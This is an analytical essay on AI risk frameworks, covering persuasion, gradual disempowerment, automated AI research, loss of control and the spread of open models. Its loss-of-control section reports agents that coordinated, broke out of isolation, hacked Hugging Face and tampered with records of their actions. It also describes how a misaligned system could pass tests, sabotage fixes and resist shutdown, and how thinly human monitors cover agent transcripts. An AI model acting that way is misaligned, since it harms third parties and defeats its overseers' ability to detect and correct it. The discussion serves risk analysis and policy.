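Pandemics and large cyberattacks begin with an event that people can recognise, even if late, but a change in what people believe or in who holds power may not. If AI added a little to such a change every month, the total could go unnoticed under a framework designed for catastrophic events. Much of the dispute over such harms concerns persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its main safety framework in April 2025.

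### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In OpenAI's original framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The 2025 version has no level for persuasion and doesn't include it among the Research Categories, which are tracked less closely.

OpenAI wrote that it made the change because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle persuasion by other means. Its rules prohibit political campaigning and lobbying with its products, it investigates influence operations, and it supports standards and state laws that would help people tell where AI-generated content came from. Its legal framework also covers manipulation.

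OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz inferred that it was the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because he could find no other technical explanation. That is a reasonable guess, but persuasion might instead fail the severity criterion. OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election might directly cause none of these. Persuasion might also fail the "net new" criterion, since governments and advertisers could already influence millions of people in 2021.

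Mowshowitz accepted part of OpenAI's reasoning. He wrote that if society can deal with a harm after it starts, even imperfectly, that is a good reason to leave it out. He also agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But he objected that strong persuasion could prevent that response, because the AI might persuade people not to stop or undo the harm.

If voters and legislators regularly consult an AI model that argues very well against limits on its own use, fewer of them may want to limit it the longer they wait. Other harms rarely work like this. A wave of fraud, for example, doesn't convince banks that fraud is acceptable. Mowshowitz thought the problem with persuasion would start well below the old Critical level. A model at that level might even convince its testers that it wasn't dangerous, in which case the test would not reveal the danger.

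How serious this is depends on how strong and lasting AI persuasion becomes. A model that slightly changed a few minds would leave plenty of people to oppose it. However, a company can reasonably keep testing for extreme persuasion even if it isn't convinced that models will become that persuasive. Testing is far less burdensome than restricting a model, so the case for tracking persuasion is stronger than the case for withholding a persuasive model.

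### Thresholds that include persuasion

Karnofsky left fraud off his list of candidate thresholds but included persuasion. His threshold applies to a model that dramatically increases what professional persuaders achieve per dollar, measured for instance by the number of people who change their vote. He worried about three consequences:

- If developers ban political persuasion, the main users may be people willing to break the rules or steal a model, which could systematically affect elections.
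- If developers allow it, rich people and organisations may find it easier to turn money or computing power into political power.
- A model that far outperforms professionals may be an early sign of more extreme abilities, such as manipulating a developer's staff into switching off safeguards.

Karnofsky thought that undermining the legitimacy of elections could plausibly be as costly as the other threats on his list, but he found the damage hard to quantify and gave no dollar estimate. Unlike fraud, an election has a set date and a result that is difficult to overturn afterwards, so thousands of small acts of persuasion can have a single, lasting effect.

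Karnofsky suggested that when a model reaches the threshold, there should be a closer review of how it persuades people and whether it favours some views. He wrote that in some cases the best course might be to let everyone use the model for persuasion, so that rule-breakers gain no special advantage. A threshold can therefore be useful even if nobody yet knows whether to restrict the capability.

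Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Under this definition the harm must be severe, but it can build up gradually.

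DeepMind's threshold is also narrower than Karnofsky's because it covers only manipulation. A model that changed millions of votes by presenting accurate facts could reach Karnofsky's threshold, but it would be odd to call this manipulation.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how persuasive AI models and skilled people are. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

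In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a human who tried to increase that agreement, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

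The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Every group of humans achieved less:

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Rise in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
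| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to do well. They chose the policies, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance.

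Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims in each conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making things up. This makes it less likely that audiences will protect themselves by rejecting false arguments. A platform could instead slow the AI down or shorten its messages, but that would also make it less useful for most other purposes.

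The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while conversations with professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

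### From one conversation to a whole society

The study shows that AI can be more persuasive than experts in text, but it doesn't measure harm, since raising support for a policy or a charity is not damage in itself. The participants were also paid and had agreed to give a stranger several minutes of attention, conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues say are hard to reproduce elsewhere. They add that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

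Suppose a campaign gets one voter in 20 to have such a conversation shortly before a referendum, and the effects match those in the study. Average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.65 points immediately and would still be about 0.1 points higher months later. A rise in agreement doesn't translate directly into votes, and the other side would probably use AI too. Still, a small temporary shift could decide a very close vote. It would then matter little that the effect fades, because people would already have voted.

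For slower changes in opinion, it matters more whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a lasting effect of 2 points from one conversation could be unimportant or the start of a much larger change. Mowshowitz's objection depends on whether the effects last and accumulate, since it is much harder for persuasion to disable a response if people return to their old views within months.

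The study doesn't establish whether models have reached Karnofsky's threshold either, because that threshold is based on persuasion per dollar. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour and participants about £12. At those rates, a 14-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £35, or roughly £5 per point of agreement. If running the AI costs 50 pence per conversation, an invented figure, each point costs about 26 pence, or about one-twentieth as much as with a canvasser. But if canvassers earned £15 an hour, the AI would be less than four times as cost-effective as they are. A campaign might also have cheaper methods than conversation, such as television advertising.

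Even equal access to persuasive AI might not spread influence equally. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals, and accurate models could leave voters better informed. The effect on society depends on who uses the models and what kind of persuasion the models replace.

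### Harm that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when people lose control of a very powerful AI system. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption weaken society over time, until it collapses after a shock that it could once have survived.

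*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society gradually, without a sudden catastrophe. Economies, governments and cultures have had to serve people to some extent because they have relied on human labour, thought and consent. Workers could strike, customers could shop elsewhere and voters could remove a government. If AI does more of the work, these pressures may weaken. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less to fear from a general strike.

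The shared argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Each step is small enough to tolerate, and usually benefits whoever takes it.
2. Together, the steps weaken the institutions that people would use to change course.
3. At some point, those institutions become too weak to reverse the change.
4. So society can suffer an irreversible catastrophe even though no single step seemed to justify preventing it.

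The first premise is easy to believe, because a company that replaces staff with AI may save money, and one that refuses may lose business to rivals. The second is less certain, because AI could also strengthen institutions, for instance by helping tax authorities find fraud or citizens understand a proposed law.

The third premise is the hardest to test. Past recoveries from severe concentrations of power seem to count against it, but they often depended on soldiers who refused to shoot or workers who stopped working. If AI could replace both, those recoveries would be weaker evidence against the premise.

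An example with invented numbers shows how a change could become irreversible while institutions still seemed to work. Suppose reversing it would take five years of work by institutions at full strength, and their strength falls by 10 percent a year until they finish. They do a full year's work in the first year, 0.9 in the next, then 0.81, and so on. The total never exceeds 10 years' worth, however long they continue.

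If the institutions start at once, they finish in the seventh year. If they wait six years, they can still do 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3, years' worth of work, which is just enough but takes them 27 years. If they wait seven years, they can do only about 4.8 years' worth and never finish, although they still have 48 percent of their original strength when they start.

In the earlier model of fraud and pandemics, the response lag was the same no matter when people began responding. In this model, the lag grows the longer they wait and eventually becomes infinite. This result depends on institutions weakening steadily. If early work slows the decline, society has more time, and if institutions are not weakening at all, there is no deadline.

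This argument challenges the premise that dispersed damage gives society time to respond, but it doesn't refute the rule that developers should prevent harms that can't be contained later. A gradual harm that is irreversible could meet both Karnofsky's damage criterion and OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test. OpenAI also requires a plausible path to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant capability, and these requirements are harder to meet.

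### Does gradual harm leave time to act?

Those obstacles also support the best defence of narrow frameworks. A harm that takes ten years leaves time for research, lawsuits and several elections, and people can adjust their response as they learn. A capability threshold depends on testing one model. No such test could show whether AI will weaken democracy, because that depends on who owns the systems, how many organisations adopt them and what laws apply. If one developer withheld its model, almost nothing might change, since employers could buy a similar one elsewhere.

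*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that safeguards on individual models can't resolve concentrated power and inequality, and that these problems are matters for competition policy, labour protections and government.

This defence is weaker for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with professionals in controlled experiments, and a developer could do the same before release. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have dropped a broad category such as "harm to democracy" and kept measuring how well its models persuade.

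Time also helps only if someone is able and willing to act, as the slow response to sexual deepfakes showed. The problem could be worse when the harm is itself a transfer of power, because the people gaining power are then best able to stop the process, and those losing it become less and less able to make them stop it.

Governments could adapt if-then commitments to this problem by tying them to conditions in society instead of a model's abilities. For example, a law could require tax reform once wages fell below a certain share of national income. Legislators would make this commitment while workers and voters still had influence. A later legislature could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

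### What experts consider most severe

Frameworks would probably look different if they covered the risks that worry experts most. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

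They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to rights or democracy. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The first two largely overlap with the weapons, cyber and autonomy risks that most company frameworks share, but the other three do not.

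| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The risks of environmental harm and of inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10 percent with such measures in place. Like centralisation of power, these would probably build up gradually. The experts' general worries were similar. When asked to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent chose centralisation of power and 22.1 percent chose disinformation and influence.

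The percentages are poor forecasts. The panelists were specialists in AI risk and may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own subjects. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures are taken. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, but the result suggests how pessimistic the individual estimates are.

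The ranking is somewhat more informative than the percentages, although the top five differed in average severity by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The survey may have understated gradual harms. Its five-year horizon excludes later damage, and Saeri and colleagues note that its severity levels may be easier to imagine for security threats than for slow social change. Even so, centralisation of power ranked close to weapons and cyberattacks.

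The experts also considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues observe that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. This supports the worry that people will have time to respond to gradual harm but won't use it.

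The survey didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost. Its results give governments and companies good reason to look for a response to centralised power and false information, but that response may have little to do with capability thresholds.

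## Automated AI research and loss of human control

Automated AI research and loss of human control could each weaken society's response to other harms, so company frameworks list them alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Automated research could create new dangers faster than people can build countermeasures, and a system outside human control could resist the people trying to stop it. However, an AI model does not hurt anyone just by helping to build a better model, and a system may do no damage for months after its developer loses control of it.

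### How each risk weakens a response

The American rules on screening DNA orders will come fully into force about 29 months after the first clear warning. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast as it is today, AI would advance as much in those 29 months as it would in about 24 years at today's pace. Testers would also have a tenth as long to examine each new model before the next one arrived, so they would be more likely to miss a danger.

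AI would also help with the remedies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expect defenders to keep up best in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. They note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Faster research may therefore speed up the design of a remedy much more than its deployment.

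Loss of control would interfere more directly with efforts to counter the harm. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might resist being fixed. It could behave well during tests to hide the problem, sabotage research on a fix, and keep running after an order to shut down.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two risks could combine. Companies are handing more of their research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A misaligned agent that helped train its successor could pass on its faults, and if it also helped test the successor, the developer might not find out. The successor would be more capable, which would make its faults harder to detect.

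### Why the frameworks include them

OpenAI called self-improvement "potentially irremediable" because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track. Its definition of the Critical level has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a model that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Three months at that speed would contain 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, so a developer that waited for the lagging indicator would confirm the danger only after much of the acceleration had happened.

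Measuring the acceleration earlier is also difficult. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

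Karnofsky used automated AI research partly as a stand-in for the many unrelated risks that might come from AI able to do research by itself in many fields. A developer that built such AI might therefore face several dangers at once, each needing its own countermeasure. These protections would also take a long time to prepare. When he wrote in 2024, the science of detecting and controlling "rogue" AI was young, and nobody knew when it would become reliable.

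In its current framework, Meta covers loss of control by asking whether its means of control still work. It looks for two failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in use. In one scenario, development speeds up until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta thinks loss of control may be about as likely when a company uses a model internally as when it releases one.

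Damage estimates for automated AI research and loss of human control are the most speculative in this debate. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so analysts have no past loss to start from, as they do with COVID-19 for pandemics and NotPetya for cyberattacks. They also have no reliable way to choose between a yearly chance of 0.01 percent and one of 1 percent, though the expected loss would differ a hundredfold. Meta calls its threat modelling in this area "nascent", and OpenAI lists the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown only among its Research Categories.

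### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks that each was meant to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated, reached the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI and METR published accounts of the incident in August, and METR's investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

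That month OpenAI also announced the two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. In September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside system without permission. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that systems from Anthropic, Google and Meta also carried out break-ins. They class the year's incidents as "bounded" loss of control, meaning people could still contain the damage, though perhaps at great cost.

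These events give some support to responding after harm begins. OpenAI identified its agents, contained them and added controls, and the known damage was far below the minimum in any company's framework.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The September incident happened despite the controls OpenAI had added over the summer.

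The record also omits any incidents that nobody noticed, and their number is unknown. The agents involved were less capable than the ones that worry people most. A company can stop an agent that runs on its own computers by switching off those computers, but Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could continue elsewhere, in persistent networks that would be hard to contain.

Noticing such a system might depend on human reviewers, who see very little of what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50, which AI systems have already filtered and summarised. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, staff would take almost two years to clear them at the usual rate. They would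 surely work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting while flags accumulated.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic said in November that its Claude models had written more than 90 percent of the code it was adding to its systems. The share of its AI research that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People disagree about whether this help will make progress accelerate by itself.

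Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff or computing power. It holds if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, which they put at about 1;
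- the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests;
- the number of points that models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at about 6.5.

Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from two Claude models that were 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the actual figure even lower.

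This is useful evidence that the acceleration hadn't yet become self-sustaining, but the margin is small. The 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the last eight points had brought all of the gain and the first eight none, the recent figure would be about 19 percent.

The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of the return to research in three subfields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using those values instead of 1 lowers the threshold to between 8 and 13 percent, a range that includes the 9 percent estimate.

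Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold had not been reached, citing an earlier version of the same economic work, but they warn about what may come next. They report tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that take people months. If AI then took over all AI research, the returns to research stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months.

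Those conditions may be hard to meet. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so adding more researchers, human or artificial, may only increase competition for the same chips. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might speed up progress in narrow areas with quick, clear feedback, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere stayed slow. Some of the people giving the warning, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for AI companies. They know more than outsiders about how much AI contributes to research, but their employers benefit if people believe the technology will soon be enormously powerful.

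AI progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that could bring a single burst of progress. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that internal AI systems likely contributed. Anthropic also announced that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI.

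### What speed means for advance controls

A modest acceleration in AI progress could make a response too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer needs 12 months to build a safeguard and sees a warning sign when a dangerous capability is 18 months away at today's pace. At that pace, the developer finishes six months early. If progress is twice as fast, the capability arrives in nine months and the safeguard is three months late. If progress is ten times as fast, the developer has less than two months. In this example, a developer who waits for the warning will be late if progress is more than one and a half times as fast as today.

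If progress stays close to its present pace, developers have time to learn from each model before deciding how much to restrict the next one. Strict limits on automated research would then have large drawbacks and little benefit. If progress is much faster, developers and governments would have to prepare the controls beforehand. Chan and colleagues propose doing this and activating the controls as evidence emerges, much like an if-then commitment. For example, governments could prepare to pause particular research workloads in a data centre or to limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

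Regular reporting on how much research AI does would be much less burdensome, and it would be useful under either approach because nobody can activate a control on time without knowing how fast progress is. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report the level of automation for each kind of research task. A company-wide average could hide a line of research that AI already runs from start to finish.

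Slower progress would do less to prevent loss of control, because companies could still hand over too many decisions. They have a strong incentive to do so, because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic reports that about 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input. People still make the main decisions about training and releasing models, but they may not make them independently. In a recent trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, 86 percent of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, but requiring a person to approve every large training run would offer little protection if that person nearly always accepted the agent's advice.

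## Building up society's defences instead of restricting AI

A developer can keep a dangerous capability from attackers only until someone else publishes a model that has it. Some researchers conclude that governments should put less effort into restricting capabilities and more into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. They accept that AI could help people do great damage, but think restricting leading models is a poor long-term solution.

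### How a capability spreads

Two trends make it cheaper to reproduce a capability. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine them in one formula:

performance = *a*(*h*(investment))

Here *h* converts dollars into computation and *a* converts computation into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. A given budget also buys higher performance, so the developers with the largest budgets tend to reach new capabilities first.

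Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computation per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for this kind of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million after one year, $8 million after two and $600,000 after four. Costs may fall at a different rate for language models, but in 2022 one company claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which is a similar rate of decline.

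Leaders lose their advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better version. If advice on making a known pathogen has a similar ceiling, followers could catch up on that task while remaining behind in other areas of science.

Attackers may not have to wait for training to become cheap, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

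### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall capability between January and May 2026. This gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The gap between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed on cyber tasks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short exercises, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as one almost seven months old. AISI cautioned that open models might take longer to match the large jump that Mythos Preview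 and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The most recent figures are similar. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Other tests show longer lags. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across several subjects, according to Signal and Syntax (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

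Many attackers also lack the hardware for the best open models. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the best open model that fits on a single chip is much weaker. Attackers could rent a larger system, though its owner might notice what they were doing.

Users who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, according to the US standards agency NIST (2026). They have little need to do this with GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

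### The argument against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means keeping a capability from reaching more people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can gain "a few months" at most, so the urgent task is to prepare for the capability becoming widely available. They were answering a critic of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommended resilience, society's ability to absorb an attack or failure and recover from it. That essay also predicted that AI would change the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt new tools. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who can use a new tool immediately.

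Nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are widely known. To stop AI from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models and access to commercial ones, and perhaps control what researchers publish. These powers would probably grow with each new model. The restrictions could still fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences.

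Resilience spreads the work among many defenders, so a failure by any one of them matters less. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could download these tools freely, but the tools became a standard part of defence because software owners had better access to their own systems and paid for the work. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. The government later lifted most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking.

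Both examples come from software, so they are weaker evidence about biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the transition may be difficult. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major websites, and the two expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run.

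Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak policymaking, especially in the United States, for how little governments have done to build resilience. Resilience requires legislators, federal agencies and many local bodies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can impose restrictions on a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve ordinary policymaking than work around it. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but a developer deciding whether to release a model this month has to consider which defences already exist.

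### Adapting to a capability that has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that adaptation should complement restrictions. Adaptation means assuming that a capability will spread and trying to reduce the harm it does. The paper compares the two approaches to climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

They divide it into three kinds of measure:

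| | Election manipulation | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make harmful use harder or more costly | Criminalise interference and check that social media accounts belong to people | Agree with other countries to find and prosecute attackers |
| Defence: stop the use from succeeding | Show where images and videos came from | Find and patch flaws with AI |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election | Provide backup power and rehearse repairs |

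Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, so even a completed vote can sometimes be remedied. But a court or election authority needs strong evidence before ordering a new vote, and voters may still believe what misled them the first time.

To adapt, society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then repeat the process as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They suggest example measures but don't claim that any particular one would work. They also recommend that companies release models in stages to give society more time.

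### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, explains how to use that time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that terrorists might use AI in an attack that kills thousands or millions. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's proposal to keep dangerous models from terrorists by controlling chips, securing model weights and putting safeguards on models.

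Toner's reason is that a policy can target either the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability. The most advanced models need enormous computing clusters, so governments have only a few developers to watch. But a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox is no less dangerous when it becomes cheaper to build, and governments would have to watch more people every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

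Toner calls the time before a foreseeable capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by slowing the capability's spread for a limited time, or by forecasting the capability earlier. She therefore supports some delay, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, but she objects to making indefinite delay the main plan.

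An example with invented numbers shows how delay and preparation fit together. Suppose a capability adds $1 billion a month to expected losses once attackers have it. A defence that would prevent three quarters of those losses takes ten months to build. These are the expected losses over the 24 months after a leading developer first reaches the capability:

| | Attackers get it immediately | Attackers get it four months later |
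|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the defence | $24 billion | $20 billion |
| Work on the defence starts immediately | $13.5 billion | $9.5 billion |

The four-month delay saves $4 billion once, whether or not anyone builds the defence. The defence saves $10.5 billion in the first 24 months and another $9 billion each year after. An extra month of delay saves $1 billion until the defence is ready, but only $250 million afterwards. The case for restricting the model therefore weakens as the defence improves.

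### Which defences can be ready in time

If attackers get a capability four to seven months after the leading developers, some defences can be ready by then and others can't.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for one software flaw | About two weeks to write and a median of 43 days to install | Usually, though many users take longer |
| Fixes for the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported | Well over a year at the pace of mid-2026 | No |
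| Spare transformers for a power grid | More than a year for a large one | No, unless the operator already has spares |
| Masks | Little time if a government has a stockpile | Yes, with a stockpile |
| Vaccine | 307 days for COVID-19, with a target of 100 | Work on a specific vaccine can't start until scientists know the agent |
| American rules on DNA orders | About 29 months from Anthropic's warning to full effect | No |
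| EU ban on undressing tools | More than six months between approval and taking effect | Barely, even without counting the years before approval |

If a capability spreads within four months of the first model having it, a defence that takes 29 months will be ready in time only if work begins 25 months before that first model has the capability. The work would have to start on the basis of a forecast, and few legislators would act that early on a prediction.

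Governments can use the time gained by delaying an AI model to build vaccine factories, develop drugs that work against many viruses and improve disease monitoring, even though vaccine developers still won't know which virus an attacker will choose.

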